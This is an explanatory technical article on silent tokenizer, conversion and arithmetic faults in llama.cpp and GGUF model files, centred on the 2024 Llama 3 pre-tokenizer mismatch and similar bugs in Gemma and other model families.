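# llama.cpp tokenizer and model-conversion bugs: the Llama 3 pre-tokenizer mismatch and similar faults

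## How text becomes tokens, and what a GGUF file must carry

llama.cpp is an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers, with no need for a company's servers. The programmer Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA model on a MacBook. Its first README contained the remark "I have no idea if it works correctly", which Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, quotes in a note on the project. The program has since become basic equipment for local AI. Its engine also runs inside Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, three applications for using models at home, according to Sun (2026), in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*. On November 13, 2026 Bevenius (2026), in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, announced version 1.0.0.

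llama.cpp does not normally run a model in the form in which its maker publishes it. Somebody first has to rewrite the model in another file format, GGUF, and the program then has to handle text exactly as the original software would. More than once, one of these steps has gone wrong without anyone noticing at first. The model loaded and wrote good sentences, but its answers were worse than those the same model gave in the original software. The best-known case concerned Meta's Llama 3 in April and May 2024. Users and developers have traced similar faults in Google's Gemma and in other model families.

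### From the publisher to the user's computer

Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone may download, usually publish them on Hugging Face's website as a folder of weight files, settings and tokenizer files. A conversion script turns that folder into a single GGUF file. According to Hugging Face's *llama.cpp* documentation, the script loads the model's settings, extracts the vocabulary and tokenizer configuration, and looks up the model's architecture in a registry to find the right converter. The converter renames the weight arrays, rearranges some of them, and writes everything to the GGUF file.

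The weights are then quantized, or stored with fewer bits, which saves memory but is known to reduce accuracy. People upload the results back to Hugging Face for others to download. Some model makers quantize their own models. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, usually produces 4-, 5-, 6- and 8-bit versions with llama.cpp and refers users to the community for other versions. Outsiders supply many other files. For instance, the uploader nicolasembleton offers quantized versions of a Liquid AI model in *LFM2.5-2.6B-GGUF*. In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion, commenters remembered the uploader TheBloke, who once covered a huge range of models but has since stopped. They also praised Unsloth for quickly publishing quantized versions of the major models.

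A model's maker, a volunteer, the llama.cpp developers and the makers of LM Studio may all have handled the model before someone types a question into the application. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted on March 30, Gerganov explained why local models often work badly with coding agents. He described a long chain of fragile components from different parties and warned users that what they observe is very probably "still broken in some subtle way". He mostly blamed chat templates, prompt construction and the software around the model.

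### From text to token IDs

A language model computes with numbers, so a tokenizer must first convert the text into numbers. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces, called tokens, each with a numeric token ID. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. As Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, the ID is a row number in a table of vectors learned in training, and the model calculates with the vector in that row. The model never receives the text itself, so if an ID is wrong, the model uses the wrong vector, and no later step checks that vector against the text.

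Most current models use tokens made by byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the tokenizer, an algorithm finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a body of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats. In the string "aaabdaaabac", Karpathy and Turgutlu join "aa" first, then "ab", then the two resulting tokens, which shortens the string from eleven symbols to five. The joins form a list in order of priority. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the joins in that order.

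On its own, BPE would also join pieces of different words. In the sample paragraph that Karpathy and Turgutlu use, the most common pair is the letter "e" followed by a space. Tokenizers therefore first run a pre-tokenizer, usually a regular expression (a compact pattern for matching text), which cuts the text into chunks. BPE never joins pieces across a cut.

A toy tokenizer shows how much depends on those cuts. Let its single characters be the space (written ␣, ID 0), "I" (1), "a" (2), "s" (3) and "t" (4), and let it have five joins:

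| Priority | Join | New token | Token ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | at | 5 |
| 2 | ␣ + s | ␣s | 6 |
| 3 | ␣s + at | ␣sat | 7 |
| 4 | I + t | It | 8 |
| 5 | s + at | sat | 9 |

Suppose the pre-tokenizer splits the sentence "It sat" before the space, into the chunks "It" and "␣sat". The two letters in "It" join to form the token with ID 8. In "␣sat", "a" and "t" join first, then the space and "s", and then those two pairs join to form the token with ID 7. The model receives 8, 7.

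If the cut moves one character to the right, the chunks become "It␣" and "sat". The space is no longer in the same chunk as the "s", so it stays a separate token. In "sat", "a" and "t" join, and then "s" joins the result. The model receives 8, 0, 9. Both sequences turn back into "It sat", but the training data for a model that used the original rule contained the sentence only as 8, 7.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the token sequence a tokenizer produces for a text canonical and every other valid sequence non-canonical. The number of non-canonical sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. The Llama 3.1 pre-tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, with the same weights and text, the mismatch happened to help, and the model's accuracy on sums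 with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

### What a converted model must reproduce

The GGUF specification belongs to ggml, the library of numerical routines underneath llama.cpp. It asks for one file with all the information needed to load a model, and it stores everything other than the weights under named keys. To behave like the original, the file and the program together have to reproduce:

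- the weights, under the right names and in the layout that llama.cpp expects;
- the vocabulary in the order of its IDs, with a type for each token (normal, unknown, control, user-defined, unused or byte) and, for BPE, the list of joins;
- the pre-tokenizer;
- the special tokens, which mark such things as the beginning of a text (the BOS token) or the end of a reply;
- the chat template, the pattern of special tokens and line breaks that a chat model was trained to expect around each message;
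- the model's arithmetic, meaning the exact series of calculations that turns token IDs into a prediction.

The key for the tokenizer's type gives only a family, such as "GPT-2 style BPE", and two models of the same family may split text with quite different regular expressions. llama.cpp has used a separate key for the pre-tokenizer since the Llama 3 fix in 2024, but the specification distributed with ggml 0.9.7 lists no standard key for it.

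The characters of a special token can be read as that single token or as ordinary text, and the program has to know which is meant. In Google's Gemma 4, the marker that opens a turn in a conversation has the ID 105, but a commenter on Hacker News worked out that the same characters become four other tokens when treated as ordinary text. The chat template is a small program in a language called Jinja, which llama.cpp runs with its own interpreter. Gemma 4's template is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a May 2026 article from the makers of a library for local models. Slightly wrong templates have been a separate fault in several model families.

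A GGUF file records the name of the model's architecture and its dimensions, but not its calculations. The specification defers a description of those to "a future extension". Under llama.cpp's contributor guide, developers therefore define each new architecture in the program and build its calculations from ggml's operations.

llama.cpp, in other words, does not run the model maker's code. It has its own tokenizer and its own version of the arithmetic, written in C++, and that is a large part of its appeal: a user needs no Python installation and none of the heavy software around it. The price is that people must write everything twice and keep the two versions in step. The specification itself cautions that tokenizers working from the embedded vocabulary "may have lower accuracy than the original tokenizer", and recommends a more accurate one where the program supports it.

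A reimplemented pre-tokenizer can match the original exactly. *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) replaced the regular expression behind the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 pre-tokenizers with a hand-built algorithm, and the results were identical in their tests. A missing key matters more, because the GGUF specification lets the program "either default or error as appropriate". If the program uses a default, it keeps running, perhaps with another model's rule, whereas an error would stop it and lead someone to investigate.

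### Three levels of fidelity

A converted model's fidelity is measured against a reference implementation. For most models, this is the tokenizer and code in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), the announcement that Gerganov's team was joining Hugging Face, calls Transformers the "source of truth" for model definitions. A converted model can match the reference implementation at three levels.

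Two implementations of the same tokenizer must produce identical token IDs for the same text. If they agree on 99 texts out of 100, there is still a fault.

At the level of probabilities, the same IDs should give nearly the same output. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Two correct programs may still differ in the last decimals, because computers round and the order of additions affects the result. A common measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reference gives token *i* the probability *p*(*i*) and the converted model gives it *q*(*i*), the divergence is

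D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*i*) · log( *p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*) ),

summed over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A tool that comes with llama.cpp computes its average over a long test text, and also counts how often both models rank the same token first.

The converted model should do as well as the original on tests or real work. Users care about this, but it is the least precise of the three comparisons, because the two models can score equally even when their token IDs differ, and a lower score does not show where the loss arose.

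Quantization deliberately gives up some accuracy in the model's predicted probabilities to save memory. In llama.cpp's 2024 measurements of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, going from 16 to about 8 bits per weight cut the file from 14.97 to 7.96 GiB. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a test text, went from 6.2332 to 6.2343, an increase far smaller than the stated uncertainty of about 0.038 on each figure. A tokenizer mismatch saves no memory, and using a larger file does not fix it. Comparing files of different precision does not reveal it either, because both go through the same llama.cpp tokenizer. The divergence between their predictions can be close to zero while both work from the wrong token IDs.

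An unintended mismatch can come from the GGUF file or from llama.cpp itself. Suppose the conversion script for an invented model, Heron, writes the wrong ID for the token that ends the model's replies. This is a conversion fault, and it affects every GGUF file made with that script, including quantized copies. Updating llama.cpp will not correct the ID in the file, so users have to download a remade file or override the setting by hand. Now suppose the file is correct, but llama.cpp's code for Heron's pre-tokenizer treats accented capitals as punctuation. This is a runtime fault, and updating llama.cpp fixes it for every Heron file that users already have. Conversion faults are harder to fix because each uploader has to remake their files, and some uploaders, like TheBloke, are no longer active.

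### Why the faults are silent

The program doesn't crash, because the wrong tokens are still valid ones. In the toy tokenizer, 8, 0 and 9 each have a row in the table of vectors, so the program can fetch those rows, run the whole calculation and print a reply. To detect the mistake, it would have to compare its tokens with the reference tokenizer's output, which it does not have.

A wrong token sequence is hard to detect from the model's reply. Zheng and colleagues fed random non-canonical tokenizations of English prompts to three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) and tested them on 20 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. The models still wrote their replies in correct token sequences, whatever they had received. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama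 3.1 fell from 82.0% to 70.3%. That is a serious loss on a benchmark, but a user would see about one extra wrong answer in every nine problems, and the wrong answers would be in good English. Most people would blame a small model, heavy quantization or a bad prompt.

Given prompts split into single characters, models without instruction tuning produced obviously garbled text, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that both base and chat models process the odd sequences rather like misspelled text. A base model continues in the same style and drifts into nonsense, while a chat model has learned to answer in a separate turn and need not copy the style of the question. The fault is therefore harder to notice in chat models, which are the ones most people run.

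This tolerance is weaker outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages. Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its normal performance on average, while Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% and Qwen3 8B lost 11.4%. The models were significantly more sensitive in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many small pieces. A fault that testers barely notice in English may therefore seriously degrade results in another language.

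Neither experiment closely imitates a real conversion error. Both split whole prompts at random, whereas a wrong pre-tokenizer changes the tokens only where its rule splits the text differently from the correct one. Zheng and colleagues found that losses were smaller when a sequence was closer to the canonical one, so a wrong pre-tokenizer might affect ordinary prose very little and long numbers or program code more. Ghosh and Jyothi also left the special tokens intact, so their percentages do not measure the effect of a missing BOS token or a broken chat template.

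## The Llama 3 pre-tokenizer mismatch of April and May 2024

Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024. The next day, llama.cpp's developers were reviewing *Support Llama 3 conversion* (pcuenca, 2024), a proposed code change submitted as pull request #6745. Gerganov merged it on April 21. Much of the work before the merge concerned the tokens that end a reply. Gerganov wrote a function that recognises them, and code that looks for them when the GGUF file does not list them. None of the pull request's commit titles mentions the pre-tokenizer.

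At the time, llama.cpp had a single function for splitting text into chunks before BPE tokenization. It imitated GPT-2's splitting rule and ran for every model with a BPE tokenizer. Llama 2 had never used this function because its tokenizer is SentencePiece, but Llama 3 uses BPE. llama.cpp therefore applied the vocabulary and merges from Llama 3's GGUF files to text split by GPT-2's rule.

### A wrong sum

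Users could test a model by asking it "What is 3333+777?", a question suggested in issue #6914 on llama.cpp's GitHub page before the repair. In *GGUF*, 3thn later used the same test to ask an uploader whether a file was made with the broken or the fixed tokenizer.

Another user tried the same sum on a file with about six bits per weight and described the result in *Anyone experiences quality degrade for math question?* The model answered 11110 and gave a fairly long explanation of why that was correct. The correct answer is 4110, and 11110 is the sum of 3333 and 7777. The user could not tell whether quantization or the pre-tokenizer was to blame, and this result alone was not enough to identify the cause.

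### The two rules compared

The later fix, *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization*, contains both regular expressions. In the patterns below, ␣ is a space, `\p{L}` is any letter, `\p{N}` is any digit, `\s` is any white space, and `\r` and `\n` are line-break characters. Square brackets that open with `^` match any character not listed in them. A question mark makes the item before it optional, and a plus sign allows one or more of it.

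| Kind of text | GPT-2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions such as 's and 'll | lower case only | upper or lower case |
| Letters | `␣?\p{L}+` | `[^\r\n\p{L}\p{N}]?\p{L}+` |
| Digits | `␣?\p{N}+` | `\p{N}{1,3}` |
| Punctuation and symbols | `␣?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+` | `␣?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+[\r\n]*` |
| Line breaks | no pattern of their own | `\s*[\r\n]+` |
| Other white space | `\s+(?!\S)`, then `\s+` | the same |

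GPT-2's rule keeps the number 3333 as one chunk, while Llama 3's splits it into 333 and 3 because it allows at most three digits per chunk. The test files in #6920 list the reference tokenizers' output for 3333 as tokens 8765 and 18 for Llama 3, the single token 24840 for GPT-2, and four tokens for DeepSeek LLM, which encodes each digit separately.

GPT-2's ID doesn't apply to Llama 3, which has a different vocabulary. The tokens Llama 3 received under the wrong rule come from applying its own joins to the uncut chunk. Its tokens for 3, 33 and 333 have the IDs 18, 1644 and 8765. The join that makes 33 must come earlier in the list than the one that makes 333, because 333 is made by joining a 33 and a 3. In a chunk of four threes, BPE therefore makes two 33s before it can make a 333. It should stop there, because a vocabulary learned from chunks of at most three digits has no token for 3333.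 By this reasoning, the model received 1644, 1644 instead of 8765, 18. In the sum from #6914, only the first number changes, since 777 is one chunk under both rules.

With line breaks, GPT-2's rule makes the extra cut. When two line breaks precede "Hello", Llama 3's rule keeps the breaks together, and the model receives token 271 for the pair and 9906 for the word. GPT-2's white-space pattern leaves the last white-space character before a word out of the chunk, so that a space can be grouped with the word. But the pattern for letters accepts only a space, so the second line break ends up alone and the model receives 198, 198, 9906.

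This second case probably affected more conversations than the sum did. Llama 3's chat template puts two line breaks between the header of each message, which identifies the speaker, and the message's first word. A program that follows GPT-2's rule tokenizes the start of every system and user message incorrectly. It tokenizes the header of the coming reply correctly because no word follows the line breaks yet, so the pattern can match both together.

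llama.cpp's function was a hand-written imitation of GPT-2's regular expression, and its cuts may have differed from these in places. A later change, *llama3 custom regex split*, removed a developer's comment that described the function as "actually wrong" and pointed to GPT-2's own test as the proof.

### The repair in #6920

Gerganov's (2024) repair, *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support*, started from work by the contributors jaggzh and dragnil1 for the DeepSeek models. Review comments began on April 26. Gerganov labeled pull request #6920 high priority and merged it at the end of the month, after 61 commits.

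The conversion script now has to identify the model's pre-tokenizer from a hash of the token IDs that the reference tokenizer produces for a test text. It writes the pre-tokenizer's name, which is `llama-bpe` for Llama 3, into the GGUF file under a new key, `tokenizer.ggml.pre`. If the script does not recognise the pre-tokenizer, it stops with an error and prints an instruction to update the list of known models.

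When llama.cpp loads a BPE model, it reads the key and chooses among eight settings: Llama 3, DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeek Coder, Falcon, MPT, StarCoder, GPT-2 and a default. The regular expressions are in the program rather than the model file, so a mistake in one is a runtime fault. The developers knew of one such mistake when they merged the change. They had not found MPT's exact patterns, and a comment in the code describes their substitute as "close, but not exact".

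llama.cpp stops with an error if the key contains an unknown name. Every BPE file made before the change lacks the key, and stopping with an error would have made all of them unusable. llama.cpp instead applies the default rule to these files and prints the warnings "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!" and "CONSIDER REGENERATING THE MODEL".

Unlike the old GPT-2 function, the default applies four patterns in turn, and the last one splits digits into groups of three. An updated program therefore splits 3333 correctly even with an old Llama 3 file, but it still separates two line breaks before a word. So a user who had updated llama.cpp could no longer use the sum from #6914 to tell an old file from a new one.

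The commit also made llama.cpp put a BOS token in front of BPE text unless the setting for this was 0, whereas previously the setting had to be 1. Anyone who compared answers from before and after the update may have been testing both changes at once.

### Remade files and overridden keys

Old Llama 3 files had the right weights, vocabulary and merges, and lacked only the key that names the pre-tokenizer. The `--override-kv` option in llama.cpp can set that key to the Llama 3 value when the program loads the file, so users don't need to download many gigabytes again.

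The override did little for people who ran models through other applications. A commenter who worked on the later fault wrote that koboldcpp, a program built on llama.cpp, did not offer it, so they had to change the default pattern in koboldcpp's source code. For most users a new download was easier, and they began to ask uploaders for one. In *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, a discussion of LM Studio's community files, smcleod pasted llama.cpp's warning. The LM Studio community page also published a separate version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with "BPE-fix" in its name.

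Some uploaders preferred to wait. In *support for llama3 in autoquant*, the developer of AutoQuant, a notebook that quantizes models automatically, mentioned the many comments about GGUF tokenization and wondered whether to delay an update until the situation was clear. Another participant thought waiting might be better. A new issue had appeared in May, so by then users had reason to expect another round of repairs.

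### The fine-tune that seemed to lose its training

Sneakr opened issue #7062, *Llama3 GGUF conversion with merged LORA Adapter seems to lose training data*. Sneakr had used Unsloth's software to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, producing a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the original ones. In Python the model answered as trained, whether the adapter was merged into the weights or loaded on top. After conversion to GGUF, the model kept the speech style and humour of its training but lost its new identity, and named Meta when asked who had created it.

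Sneakr suspected that the conversion was randomly losing data, and tried several variations:

- A GGUF file with 16-bit weights and one with about 8 bits had the same fault.
- In Python, the model worked correctly with 16-bit and even with 4-bit weights.
- Merging the adapter into a GGUF file of the original Llama 3 did not help.
- Neither did loading the adapter into llama.cpp's server beside that original file.

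The first two results make quantization an unlikely cause. The last two count against Sneakr's own theory, since nobody had converted the merged model in those trials. The failing trials all used llama.cpp to process the prompt.

Style and humour are hard to measure, so people investigating the issue used a model with a "fingerprint", meaning it had been trained to give one fixed reply to a prompt. If the software reproduces the prompt as it appeared in training, the model gives that reply; otherwise it gives a different one. fimbulvntr published a 16.1 GB 16-bit GGUF model of this kind and an 83.9 MB adapter in *llama-3-instruct-fingerprint-fp16*. The test gives a yes or no result that anyone can reproduce. It does not measure how much ordinary answers suffer, because a single memorised reply may depend on the exact tokens far more than a normal conversation does.

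Two workarounds circulated, and a user copied both into *You think you could re-quant with the regex fix?*, a discussion of another uploader's files. One was to swap two patterns in the original model's tokenizer file and convert the model again. This seems unlikely to have worked with the script from #6920, which copies no patterns into the GGUF file. A changed pattern could at most change the rule's name or stop the conversion.

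The other workaround was to replace the Llama 3 pattern in llama.cpp's source code and rebuild, without changing the model file. The commenter who proposed it got the trained fingerprint reply on both a CPU and a GPU, but had tested nothing else. This is the most informative result in the dispute because only the rule for splitting text changed, while the weights and number format stayed the same.

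The pattern in #6920 was nearly a copy of Llama 3's, so the weak point was probably how llama.cpp executed it. llama.cpp relied on the standard C++ regular-expression library, which does not support notation such as `\p{L}` or a switch to ignore case in part of a pattern. The developers had to spell out the contractions in upper and lower case and write their own support for the Unicode categories. One commit leading up to #6920 is titled "shot in the dark to fix tests on Windows".

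In pull request #6965, *llama3 custom regex split*, contributors including jaime-m-p wrote a function for this rule instead of using the library. It goes through the text character by character and tries Llama 3's alternatives in their original order: contractions, letters, up to three digits, punctuation, line breaks and other white space. They also corrected a table of white-space characters. The old table contained only Unicode separators, so it lacked tabs and ordinary line breaks, which Unicode classes as control characters. They tested the result by comparing llama.cpp with the reference tokenizer on randomly generated text.

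#6965 changed the program and its tests but neither the converter nor the key. What remained wrong after #6920 was thus a runtime fault, and owners of a file with the key needed only a newer llama.cpp. The combinations were:

| Llama 3 file | Before #6920 | After #6920 | After #6965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | GPT-2 rule | Default rule and a warning | Default rule and a warning |
| With the key, in the file or by override | GPT-2 rule | Llama 3 pattern, run by the C++ library | Hand-written Llama 3 splitter |

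Many people did not know this at the time. In *Some problems again. They again found some significant error in llama.cpp*, the uploader Lewdiculous planned to remake the files once the situation had settled, and another participant regretted unknowingly making "slightly broken models". The uploader bartowski, who had taken part in the discussions of #6745 and #6920, correctly told users that the new fix was "on the generation side". He still planned to remake the files, because Meta had changed something in its repository and llama.cpp was about to support another number format.

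### Rival explanations

That format was bfloat16, which Meta had used for the published weights. Like the older FP16, it uses 16 bits per number, but it covers a much wider range with coarser steps, so converting to FP16 can lose extremely small values. bartowski expected the direct route to produce slightly more accurate quantized files. A user in the same discussion passed on a comment from #7062 that reported "no statistically significant advantage over FP16". Sneakr's model had also worked in Python with FP16 weights. The format may make a tiny difference to the weights, but it does not explain the missing identity.

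Prompt formatting is a better-supported explanation. The user who had received 11110 later repeated the sum with Llama 3's chat template and got 4110, even from an older file that triggered the warning. The user then began to doubt that the pre-tokenizer needed a repair at all. But the warning shows that the program already contained #6920, and its default rule splits 3333 as Llama 3 does, so the successful run did not test the old digit rule. The run does suggest that the missing template caused the first wrong answer, although the user had also switched from a file with six bits per weight to one with eight. Formatting is a much weaker explanation for #7062, where a new splitting rule was enough to restore the fixed reply.

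A series of Reddit posts followed the issue. The title of the third announced that someone had found the cause. A user linked to the fourth in *llama 3 bug found with gguf losing data*; according to its title, there was likely no GGUF tokenizer bug in llama.cpp. This was partly right as a reply to Sneakr's first theory, since the evidence does not show that conversion had erased any training, and files with the key were usable as they stood. But it was wrong about the tokenizer. The fingerprint result counts against it, as does a direct comparison of token IDs published on May 10 in *fix : lookup word in vocab before doing BPE merges* (tonyfettes, 2024). For the Vietnamese word "Việt" with a space before it, the reference tokenizer gave one token and llama.cpp still gave three, because the program ignored an instruction to look up whole chunks in the vocabulary before joining pieces. Gerganov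 merged that repair, also a change to the program, on May 11.

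## Faults in Gemma and other model families

A wrong text-splitting rule caused the Llama 3 bug, but converted models can also have incorrect token types, arithmetic errors or faulty chat templates. Users have encountered all of these faults in Google's Gemma models and in several other families, though llama.cpp did not always cause them.

| Case | Where the fault lay | What users needed |
|---|---|---|
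| Gemma and Gemma 2 token types, 2024 | llama.cpp's converter and program | New program and remade file |
| Gemma 4 tokenizer, 2026 | llama.cpp's program | New program |
| BitNet pre-tokenizer key, 2026 | Microsoft's conversion scripts | Remade file |
| First Gemma's activation function, 2024 | Transformers and the PyTorch version | New version of that software |
| Llama 3.1 position scaling, 2024 | Missing from llama.cpp | New program and remade file |
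| GLM-4.7-Flash expert scores, 2026 | llama.cpp | Remade file |
| Gemma 4 image and audio weights, 2026 | Uploader's file | Remade file |
| Phi-4 end token, 2025 | Microsoft's release | Corrected file |
| Gemma 4 template in Ollama, 2026 | Probably Hugging Face's link to Ollama | Another way to load the model |
| Line break beside images, 2026 | llama.cpp's server | New program |

### Vocabulary and splitting

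Google's Gemma 2 came out in June 2024, and some people converted it with code from an unfinished pull request. In *Tokenizer was broken in the PR when these were made, now fixed(?)*, Fizzarolli warned one uploader that the whole set of files, including the one with 32-bit weights, probably needed remaking from scratch. A fix arrived that evening.

A more thorough correction followed in July 2024 with llama.cpp pull request #8228, *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens*. Gemma's vocabulary has single tokens for HTML tags and for runs of spaces, which the original tokenizer matches before splitting the remaining text. llama.cpp's converter had given some of these tokens the wrong type, so llama.cpp could split a tag or a run of spaces into other tokens. The fault would have mattered most for web pages and indented code, and very little for ordinary prose.

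After the fix, the program picks out such tokens before it does anything else, and the converter marks them with the type that triggers this step. Updating llama.cpp was therefore not enough, because the change "unfortunately requires model re-conversion", according to the commit message. The same commit corrected the pre-tokenizer for MPT, which the developers had knowingly left inexact in #6920, and put the patterns for another model, Viking, in the right order. It also added a test case for Falcon that llama.cpp still failed. Later that month, compilade repaired the converter again in *convert_hf : fix Gemma v1 conversion*, because the converter had not been setting the tokens that begin and end a text for the first Gemma.

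The work on #8228 also showed that two Gemma tokenizers, either of which could count as the original, handle long runs of spaces differently. Google built Gemma's vocabulary for its own SentencePiece library, and Hugging Face has a separate implementation for Transformers. Hugging Face's version uses the token for 16 spaces even where a longer one would fit, while SentencePiece uses the longer one. If a line of code begins with 20 spaces and the vocabulary has a token for exactly that many, SentencePiece returns one token for them and Hugging Face's version returns at least two.

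llama.cpp behaves like SentencePiece here. A strict comparison with Transformers would report a fault, and a comparison with SentencePiece would report none. What matters to the model is the version Google used in training. That was probably SentencePiece, but the commit message does not settle the question.

In 2024, llama.cpp's code looked for the added tokens of Microsoft's Phi-3 in a file that the model does not have. *Tokenizer SPM fixes for phi-3 and llama-spm* made the code read them from two other files. Some of llama.cpp's server tests then failed, apparently because the corrected tokens had changed the text that the test model generated.

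ngxson's *model: support gemma 4* (2026) brought Gemma 4 to llama.cpp on April 2, 2026, and four corrections to the tokenizer followed in about a week. Pull request #21343 changed the regular expression and the handling of line breaks. #21406 added a special rule for splitting at line breaks, and #21488 corrected the step that turns token IDs back into text, for characters that the vocabulary stores byte by byte. The last was by pwilkin (2026), in *vocab: add gemma4 tokenizer tests, fix edge case*, who had first called it "Yet Another Tokenizer Fix" and this time included tests. AI Productivity's *llama.cpp Merges Gemma 4 Tokenizer Fix to Main Branch* described the symptom as garbled output and told readers to update the program and rebuild it. Nobody needed a new file for that.

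In 2026, BitNet, a Microsoft model with very low-precision weights, had the same pre-tokenizer problem as Llama 3. Microsoft's own program for the model, bitnet.cpp, is based on llama.cpp. In *fix: add missing pre-tokenizer type for GPT-2 BPE models*, raphaelbgr found mistakes in both of Microsoft's conversion scripts. One treated the tokenizer as SentencePiece, although the model uses BPE, and set the pre-tokenizer to the default. The other never wrote the pre-tokenizer key. Users saw llama.cpp's warning about degraded quality and got incoherent text. Microsoft's ready-made GGUF file had the same defect and had to be regenerated.

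After reconverting the model with corrected scripts, raphaelbgr got coherent answers on a Mac Mini and judged them as good as those from Transformers. That is weak evidence that the tokens are now right. The corrected scripts assign the model GPT-2's splitting rule, but its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, far more than GPT-2's and close to Llama 3's. If the model also shares Llama 3's splitting rule, the corrected file would repeat the April 2024 errors with digits and line breaks, and the answers would still be coherent. Comparing token IDs from llama.cpp and Transformers would show whether the file has these errors.

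### Model arithmetic and stored numbers

A model can receive the right tokens and still calculate with them incorrectly. Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, listed eight problems with the first Gemma in March of that year. The two brothers run Unsloth. Their best-known finding concerned GELU, a curve that the model applies to numbers inside each layer. Its exact form is

GELU(*x*) = *x* · Φ(*x*),

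where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Gemma needs a common approximation instead:

GELU(*x*) ≈ ½*x* · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (*x* + 0.044715*x*³))).

For an input of 1, the exact form gives 0.8413 and the approximation gives 0.8412. Such small differences can build up because every layer repeats the calculation. The exact form was the wrong choice because the weights had been trained with the approximation.

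The error was in Transformers and the PyTorch version of Gemma, not in llama.cpp. Anyone who tested a GGUF file against Transformers that month was using a faulty reference. Keras, another library for running models, had a cruder fault because it stored positions in bfloat16, which rounds large numbers so coarsely that positions 8190 and 8191 both became 8192. The brothers reported numerical errors and training losses but no benchmark scores, so it is unknown how many wrong answers these faults caused.

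Gemma 4 also had an arithmetic fault that was in llama.cpp itself. The model's settings include a limit, *c*, on the final scores used to calculate each token's probability. The limit changes a raw score *x* to *c* · tanh(*x*/*c*). llama.cpp did not read this setting until pull request #21390, one of several corrections listed in *v0.1.36 beta*, Unsloth's release notes for an April 2026 version of its software.

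The formula changes the tokens' probabilities but never which token ranks first, so a user who always took the most likely token would have seen no difference. With a limit of 30, raw scores of 30 and 24 become about 22.8 and 19.9, which makes the first token about 19 times as likely as the second instead of about 400 times. A model without the limit therefore picks the most likely token far too often.

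In January 2026, llama.cpp used the wrong scoring function for GLM-4.7-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and for each token it scores them and uses only a few. ddh0 (2026), *support Glm4MoeLite*, added the model to llama.cpp, and reviewers approved the code on January 19. Two days later, according to Unsloth's *GLM-4.7-Flash*, the developers changed the scoring function from softmax to sigmoid. Softmax converts the experts' scores into shares of a fixed total, whereas sigmoid converts each score separately. For two experts with raw scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives shares of 73% and 27%. Sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.73, or about 55% and 45% of their sum.

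Users had complained of endless loops and poor answers from GLM-4.7-Flash. AI-Radar's *Issues in the GLM-4.7-Flash implementation in llama.cpp* reported that llama.cpp's token probabilities differed markedly from those of vLLM, a program for running models on servers. Unsloth remade its files and asked everyone to download them again. Some people still got bad output afterwards, which Unsloth traced to the repeat penalty, a setting that makes a token less likely once it has appeared. The trouble stopped when they switched it off.

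Other faults appear only in long texts. Llama 3.1 encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through angles that grow with the position. For long texts, the model needs factors that slow some of these rotations, but llama.cpp did not support them at first. Morgan (2024) changed the converter to store the factors in the GGUF file and llama.cpp to use them, in *llama : add support for llama 3.1 rope scaling factors*. The change, dated July 27, improved results above 8,192 tokens.

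ubergarm, in *The first GGUF that works with long context on llama.cpp!*, tried an early version of this repair. Previous files had tended to end in gibberish and repeated strings of characters, but the new file gave reasonable output beyond about 100,000 tokens. Both the program and the file had to change, since an old file did not contain the factors. Someone who asked only short questions would have had no reason to replace it.

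Benchmark scores from before and after a repair are rare. One pair, from 2025, is for Meta's Llama 4, but it measures a fault in vLLM rather than llama.cpp. Llama 4 should rescale certain numbers separately for each of the parallel "heads" in its attention mechanism, the part that relates tokens to one another, but vLLM shared the rescaling among all the heads. According to Unsloth, the correction raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 68.58% to 71.53%.

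llama.cpp had two other faults with Llama 4, both corrected in pull request #12889. Meta had changed the position settings of the Scout version in its official files, and llama.cpp had to follow. The rescaling also includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, for which llama.cpp used 0.000001 instead of 0.00001. Transformers needed the same correction. A comparison of the two programs would thus have missed the error, because both had the wrong constant. Unsloth gives no separate scores for these repairs.

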